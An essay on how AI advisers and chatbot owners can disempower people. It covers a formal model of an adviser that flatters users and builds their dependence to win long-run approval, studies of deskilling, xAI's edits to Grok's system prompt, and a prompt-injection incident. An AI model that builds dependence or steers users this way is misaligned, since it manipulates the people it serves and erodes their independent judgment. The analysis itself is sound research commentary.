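Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, asks whether an AI that can only give advice is safe because people are free to ignore it. In his example, a driver stops checking driving directions because they are usually right. A year later, the driver follows every turn and couldn't find the way alone.

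The model tracks reliance, r, which is the share of a person's actions that follow the advice. After each message it changes as follows:

r(new) = (1 − d) × r + g × (1 − r)

Here g is how strongly the message builds reliance, and d is how quickly reliance fades by itself. If someone follows the advice 20% of the time, g is 0.1 and d is 0, reliance rises to 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 28%, at the next step and to about 35% at the one after. Each increase is smaller than the last because less independence is left to lose. If d is 0.05 instead, reliance levels off at two-thirds.

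Oberman then supposes that the adviser picks its messages to earn as much approval from its user as possible over the whole relationship. It can give the most helpful answer, which in the model builds no reliance, or a slightly less useful one that flatters the user or makes her more dependent. The second earns less approval now but more later, because a user who relies on the adviser second-guesses it less and rates it higher.

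In his numerical example, a message that builds reliance loses the adviser 0.1 points of approval and adds 0.01 points to every later round, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. If the adviser sends such a message first in a session of 15 rounds, the 14 later rounds add about 0.097 points in total, slightly less than the 0.1 lost. With 16 rounds the gain is 0.102, so the best strategy changes from always answering honestly to building reliance. If the relationship never ends and reliance doesn't fade, the adviser keeps sending these messages until the user follows it about 47% of the time, which takes 64 messages.

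A safety test that checks answers one at a time can't detect the risk that grows as a user comes to rely on an AI adviser. When she hardly relies on it, no message can change her behaviour much, so every message passes. The message that builds her reliance may even recommend exactly what she would have done anyway. A stricter test of single answers would not help, because the risk depends on how much she already relies on the adviser, and the conversation keeps changing that.

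Oberman finds that two safeguards help. A fixed limit on how much of a person's behaviour the advice may steer also limits how much control she can lose. Deleting the adviser's memory after short sessions wipes out its influence, which removes the incentive to build reliance. Both safeguards have drawbacks, since people value an assistant that remembers them, and neither undoes decisions already made.

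The model is a proof about an imagined adviser and contains no data on real ones. A chatbot trained to win approval for each answer separately would gain nothing by building reliance for later rounds. Oberman also assumes that approval rises with reliance, which is plausible, but the ratings of Claude only loosely support it. The model is least realistic in treating helping and building reliance as separate choices. In his own example, the driver stops checking because the directions are good, so an honest adviser with no strategy could produce the same dependence. Whether that is bad depends on the advice, and the model counts any good the adviser does in its favour.

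Oberman also leaves out the loss of skills. The analysis always compares the user's results with how well she did at the start, as if she could ignore the adviser at any time and still do as well alone as she did before using it.

### Doctors without their AI

A study of colonoscopies in Poland suggests that even very experienced people may do worse without AI than they used to. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. As part of a trial, the system was switched on for some days and off for others.

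*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI afterwards, a difference of 60 patients per 1,000.

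If AI caused the fall, the fall also makes the benefits of AI look larger than they are. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. Adding 8 points to the new, lower Polish rate gives about 30%, only 2 points above the doctors' rate before they had AI.

But the study could not show that AI was the cause. Nobody assigned some doctors to use AI and others to go without, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the rate. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but more of the later patients were men, who have more. The fall remained after the researchers allowed for age and sex, but they couldn't allow for every difference, and they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, did not fall.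 Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that seasonal variation could have contributed.

A larger Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is easier to record than an adenoma because it needs no laboratory test.

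| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Afterwards they seemed to keep part of the gain, but it disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed. They could have lost a little skill, but probably not as much as the doctors in Poland.

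One possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegians never relied on the AI, since it didn't help them. The two trials also used different AI systems. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, apparently did not consider the first conclusive. For now, the evidence is too mixed to conclude firmly that AI makes experienced doctors worse. Still, in a survey of American health-care workers cited by Scientific American, 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

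### Fifty-two programmers and an unfamiliar library

The evidence is stronger about people who are still learning. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Anthropic with 52 programmers who knew the language Python but had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

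The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had made more mistakes during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned to find errors.

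Keeping people away from AI was difficult. In an early pilot, about a third of the participants who were supposed to work without it used it anyway. For the main study, Shen and Tamkin moved to a different recruitment platform and watched screen recordings, which also showed them how people had used the assistant:

| What participants did with the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
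| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Started with questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Kept asking it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The people who used AI to understand the code did about as well as those who had no AI. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach. Those who asked good questions may have been keener to learn in the first place, so the table doesn't prove that asking for explanations would have helped the others. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so nobody knows how much either group remembered a month later.

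The trial used GPT-4o, which was already old when the results appeared. Shen and Tamkin expected newer coding agents, which need fewer instructions, to harm learning more, because writing a question makes people think. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) has since reported that coding agents make people more productive but harm their understanding.

### When AI helps people learn

In other experiments, AI has improved learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students studied with or without AI, then took a test that banned it. One study session without AI raised scores a great deal, and access to AI increased that gain by roughly a quarter. A smaller advantage remained a week later. Students who had studied with AI were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may have inflated their scores.

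*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares this experiment, which had 211 participants, with others. It puts the gain at 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average student up to about the 61st percentile. But in trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 people, AI improved performance while people had it, and afterwards they did about 0.42 standard deviations worse on their own, enough to move an average student down to about the 34th percentile. In a third experiment, ChatGPT improved students' essays but had no detectable effect on what they learned.

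These results conflict less than they seem to. In the experiment where AI helped, the gains were concentrated among students who had it explain concepts, while those who had it write text lost their advantage once they could no longer use it. In Liu's trials, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. The programmers showed the same pattern. The evidence also has the same weakness in each case, because people chose how to use the AI.

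An experiment with logic puzzles comes closer to testing the amount of help directly. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) randomly varied how much participants had to pay for AI help. Those who could get help cheaply asked for more of it, and their own scores improved by 1.32 points, compared with 1.95 for people who had no AI. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

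### Which skills people can afford to lose

Losing a skill is often harmless. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have satellite navigation. By their definition, these sailors aren't disempowered, since they still know where they are and can go where they want.

Calculators are similar. Someone who wants to multiply 38 by 52 and types 380 by mistake gets 19,760. He may have forgotten how to do long multiplication, but if he knows that 40 times 50 is 2,000, he will see that the answer is ten times too big. He has handed over the work but can still notice an error, and the calculator itself is almost never wrong.

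The programmers who handed everything to the AI, by contrast, had not learned enough to find errors in code they were responsible for. Suppose an AI writes 100 pieces of code, 4 of which contain a serious error, and a programmer who understands the code misses 1 of those errors while one who doesn't misses 3. For the second programmer to miss as few errors as the first, the AI would have to make only a third as many.

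AI may well improve by that much, and programming could then become a skill that few people need, like navigation by the stars. This would be harmless if something other than the programmer's knowledge, such as automatic tests or a computer-checkable proof, caught the remaining errors. But many decisions have no such check, and the errors don't become obvious later. A driver who follows bad directions soon sees that he is in the wrong street, but the Claude users who acted on false beliefs mostly went on believing them, and a patient whose doctor overlooks an adenoma is told that the result is clean.

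In those cases, some people have to keep practising without AI, and somebody has to measure how well they do. The Polish centres had figures to compare only because they switched the AI off on certain days during their trial. A hospital that leaves it on all the time would not find out whether its doctors still see what the AI misses.

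## Grok: a company that can change what a chatbot tells its users

People who stop checking a chatbot's answers are exposed to its mistakes and to anyone who can change those answers. The best-documented example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. It replies publicly on Musk's social network, X, where users often ask it to settle arguments, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. In 2025, xAI's staff repeatedly changed how Grok answered political questions, sometimes with only a few lines of text.

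### Instructions the user doesn't see

Those lines belong to the system prompt, which TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* defines as instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's messages. The model responds to both whenever someone asks a question. If the instructions describe the media as biased and a user asks whether crime is rising, the model may discount newspaper reports it would otherwise have relied on, and the user sees only the answer.

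A company can change a chatbot's answers without training a new model. An employee edits the chatbot's instructions, and the edit shapes every answer after that. If a chatbot answers 10 million questions a day and 2% of them concern politics, one edit affects 200,000 political answers within a day. A newspaper owner who wants different coverage needs editors and reporters to produce it, and some may refuse or tell a rival paper. Kulveit and colleagues worry that replacing soldiers with machines would also remove people who can refuse.

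### Three changes in six months

In February 2025, X users discovered that Grok's system prompt was stopping it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as spreaders of misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, blamed the brief block on an employee who had come from OpenAI and who, he said, had changed the prompt without approval, as Nolan reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025).

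On 14 May Grok spent several hours telling people about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, where Musk was born (heise online, *Manipulation of the system prompt*). Users noticed because they had asked about something else. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change, which it said instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised stricter checks and began publishing Grok's prompts, but Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI didn't say what had happened to the staff responsible.

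The May change was easy to catch because it was clumsy. If it had affected only answers to questions about South Africa, it would have reached mainly people who wanted to learn about the country, many of whom couldn't have told that anything was wrong.

In July the company itself changed Grok's instructions, telling it to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, 2025). According to xAI, an update late on 7 July also brought back some old instructions by mistake. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot on X, and the company later apologised for the bot's "horrific behavior" (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*).

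Grok's political answers also changed that month, which was less obvious but matters more. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* summarises a New York Times comparison of Grok's answers to 41 political questions over time. The answers moved to the right, especially on government and economics, often after complaints from Musk. On 8 July Grok said there were "potentially infinite" genders. By 11 July, under new instructions not to "blindly trust" the mainstream media, it called that idea "subjective fluff". A version for businesses, which runs without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, which is good evidence that the instructions caused most of the shift.

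### What the published prompts leave out

Publishing the prompts shows outsiders only some of what shapes Grok's answers. Soon after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users saw it search for Musk's opinions before answering questions on subjects such as immigration. The Decoder pointed out that nothing in the published prompt told it to do this. In a statement quoted by Willison, xAI said that the model had no opinion of its own but could identify xAI as its maker, so it looked for the company's view. xAI then added a line telling Grok to form its answers independently of Musk and the company.

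Musk's control was far from complete, though. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to correct Grok's politics with the system prompt, and he blamed the "garbage" in its training data. Americans asked to judge the main models released by late summer 2025 rated Grok the most left-wing, according to Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*. Outsiders can interfere too. In August 2026 Grok falsely accused Musk and called for an assassination. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) attributes this to instructions that somebody had slipped into Grok's input.

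### Whom to vote for

By October 2026 a newer model, Grok 4.7, leaned strongly to the right in at least one test. Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked it and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 American races, three times each, and required a single name. Grok named the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT named the Democrat in 97%.

Those percentages leave out refusals and minor candidates. Grok named a Republican in 952 of all 1,437 answers, or 66%, and GPT named a Democrat in 1,082, or 75%, based on the counts in 林 (2026), *AI也有政黨傾向？*. The test also used the interface for software developers. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question, although Parikh later got them to recommend candidates with simple tricks, as Сизов reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (2026).

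Much of Grok's lean seems to come from the pages it looked up. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results for 39% of its answers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). In a smaller test without web access, Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases. Convovo also found extra hidden instructions in some of the requests to Grok (mentioned in Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026)). But a strong lean doesn't prove that the owner ordered it, since by the same reasoning GPT's lean towards Democrats would prove that OpenAI had ordered that.

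The question was also unusual because it included no information about the voter. In a test during Japan's February 2026 election, Stanford APARC described imaginary voters to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The voters' policy views changed how often the models recommended a given party by 50 to 98 percentage points. A voter who explains her views may therefore get a recommendation that depends mostly on them.

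### An encyclopedia with one author

In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its language model, with about 885,000 articles. It now has more than six million. Many of the early articles closely followed Wikipedia, but *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that Grokipedia cited a larger share of unreliable sources than Wikipedia did, and that it cited the Nazi website Stormfront 42 times.

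*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared the biographies of 1,614 American politicians on Grokipedia and Wikipedia, using a program that estimates whether a sentence's writer supports conservatives or liberals. Wikipedia, for example, reports neutrally that Governor Mike DeWine signed an abortion ban, while Grokipedia's sentence about the ban calls him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". On both sites, politicians with more conservative voting records had biographies with an apparent slant further to the right, but the effect was about twice as strong on Grokipedia. The most liberal politicians' biographies leaned further left on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, so Grokipedia's slant is not simply a preference for Republicans.

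Koch and Posztos also checked whether Grokipedia favoured candidates whom Musk had supported. They compared its articles on 27 Republicans in races where his political fund had spent money with those on 31 other Republicans in similar races. The first group's articles were barely more conservative, and the difference could easily be chance. They acknowledge that their program can't reliably tell a sentence that takes sides from one that describes a politician's position.

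Grokipedia has a modest audience. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) cites an estimate of 6.7 million visits in June 2026. Other AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March, 1.4% of the roughly 25 million citations of Wikipedia. Even so, these citations mean that a ChatGPT user can receive Grokipedia's version of events without visiting the site.

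Readers can suggest corrections, and until the spring of 2026 the model usually accepted or rejected them within minutes. DiResta and Robertson found that it had stopped processing suggestions on 24 April, without any announcement. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting, and the article on Musk's company SpaceX still didn't mention that it had gone public in June. This looks more like neglect than manipulation, but either way, someone with a mistake in his biography can't get it corrected.

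### How far a conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in December, reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. In them, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, including GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

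The table compares an average version of the AI with an estimate for one that combines the most persuasive model, training and instructions. The last row is the product of the two rows above it.

| | Average | Most persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, all participants | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Change among those who disagreed at first | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
| Factual claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
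| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | 0.9 | 6.6 |

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Accuracy fell as the models made more factual claims. One version of GPT-4o was right in 62% of its claims when told to concentrate on information, compared with 78% otherwise. But the false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since a model told to make things up became less accurate and no more convincing.

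Persuasion didn't require the best AI either. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small, free model that can run on a laptop and had it write at least 12 versions of each reply. A second program then picked the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, the same as a version of GPT-4o. The owner of a chatbot company could therefore influence opinions with a fairly mediocre model, and so could many people who don't own one.

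### From the laboratory to an election

A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. That is a lot for one short conversation, but a 9-point change would have shrunk to between 3 and 4 points. The change also concerns only one policy, and a voter who dislikes a tax slightly less may still vote for the same party. The participants were paid and heard only one side during the experiment, whereas voters in a campaign also hear counterarguments from friends, opponents and newspapers. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people will choose to have long, dense political discussions with a chatbot.

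*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that only 8% of American adults said in October 2026 that they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections. Suppose 8% of a million voters ask a chatbot, and three-quarters of them, or 60,000 people, use the same one. If slanted answers lead one in fifty of those people to switch from one candidate to the other, 1,200 votes switch and the margin changes by 2,400 votes, or 0.24 percentage points. That would decide only a very close race, though a company could affect many races at once.

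### Two companies with a billion users each

Grok has a small share of the market, but the owners of larger chatbots can change their instructions just as easily. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*. In October Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. The two figures can't be added together, because they cover different periods and many people use both chatbots. Political use seems to be even more concentrated. *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms*, an analysis by the marketing company Evertune, found that 70% to 85% of Americans who asked AI about the parties or the midterm elections did so on ChatGPT.

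Google also reaches people who never open a chatbot. Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 77% of American adults now see these summaries at least sometimes.

In a list of search results, a user can quickly see that a newspaper, a government office and a campaign group describe the same event differently. A chatbot usually combines these accounts into one answer, so she has to make an extra effort to find the disagreement. If the answers are mostly good, she stops making that effort, and after a few years she may no longer know which newspaper to check them against. Some newspapers may also have closed by then because too few people visited their sites.

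Most people haven't reached that point. Among Americans who get news from chatbots, 57% say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes (Haner 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). They evidently still know or check enough to catch some of the errors.

### What limits the owners

Competition is probably the strongest limit on a company's power to change what its chatbot tells users. Grok and GPT agreed in fewer than one in ten of Convovo's races, so anyone who asked both would usually have seen that the choice was open to dispute. But this helps only people who consult more than one chatbot, and competing chatbots can share a slant. Free Systems reports that even Democrats thought almost all the main models leaned left.

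Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer more protection because a company can't secretly rewrite the instructions of a copy on somebody else's computer. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best of them were only about three months behind the best public closed models. Few people will run one at home, but a newspaper or a university could. However, open weights also let a propagandist train a small model to persuade people.

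Companies also publish rules for their models. OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Anthropic wants Claude to help users "reach their own conclusions" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Such rules make it easier to accuse a company of breaking its word, but only if someone notices the breach. Governments may also want to influence what chatbots say. An order by President Trump limits federal purchases to "ideologically neutral" models and, as Brookings points out, defines ideological bias very broadly. A company that wants government contracts therefore has a reason to adjust its chatbot for all users.

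Users can also leave, and switching takes a minute unless the chatbot has stored months of their conversations. xAI clearly has to care about quality. In October 2026 Musk announced that its assistant Grok Bot would use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* (Constantin, 2026). But a company that runs a rival's model can still give that model its own instructions.

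### What would show a lasting transfer of power

The February and May episodes were over quickly and mostly embarrassed xAI. To show lasting power, researchers would need evidence that an owner kept a slant for months, that it changed users' opinions, and that they kept using the chatbot anyway. They could put the same questions to every large chatbot each week and survey the same few thousand users over a year. Suppose Grok's answers about a wealth tax became hostile in March. If Grok users then turned against the tax while similar ChatGPT users did not, and the gap lasted until the following March, the owner would have changed users' opinions on a subject of his choice.

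It would be even more serious if politicians began to change their positions to please him, as they have sometimes done for newspaper owners. That could happen even if the chatbot persuaded hardly anyone, because politicians only have to believe that it might lose them the election.
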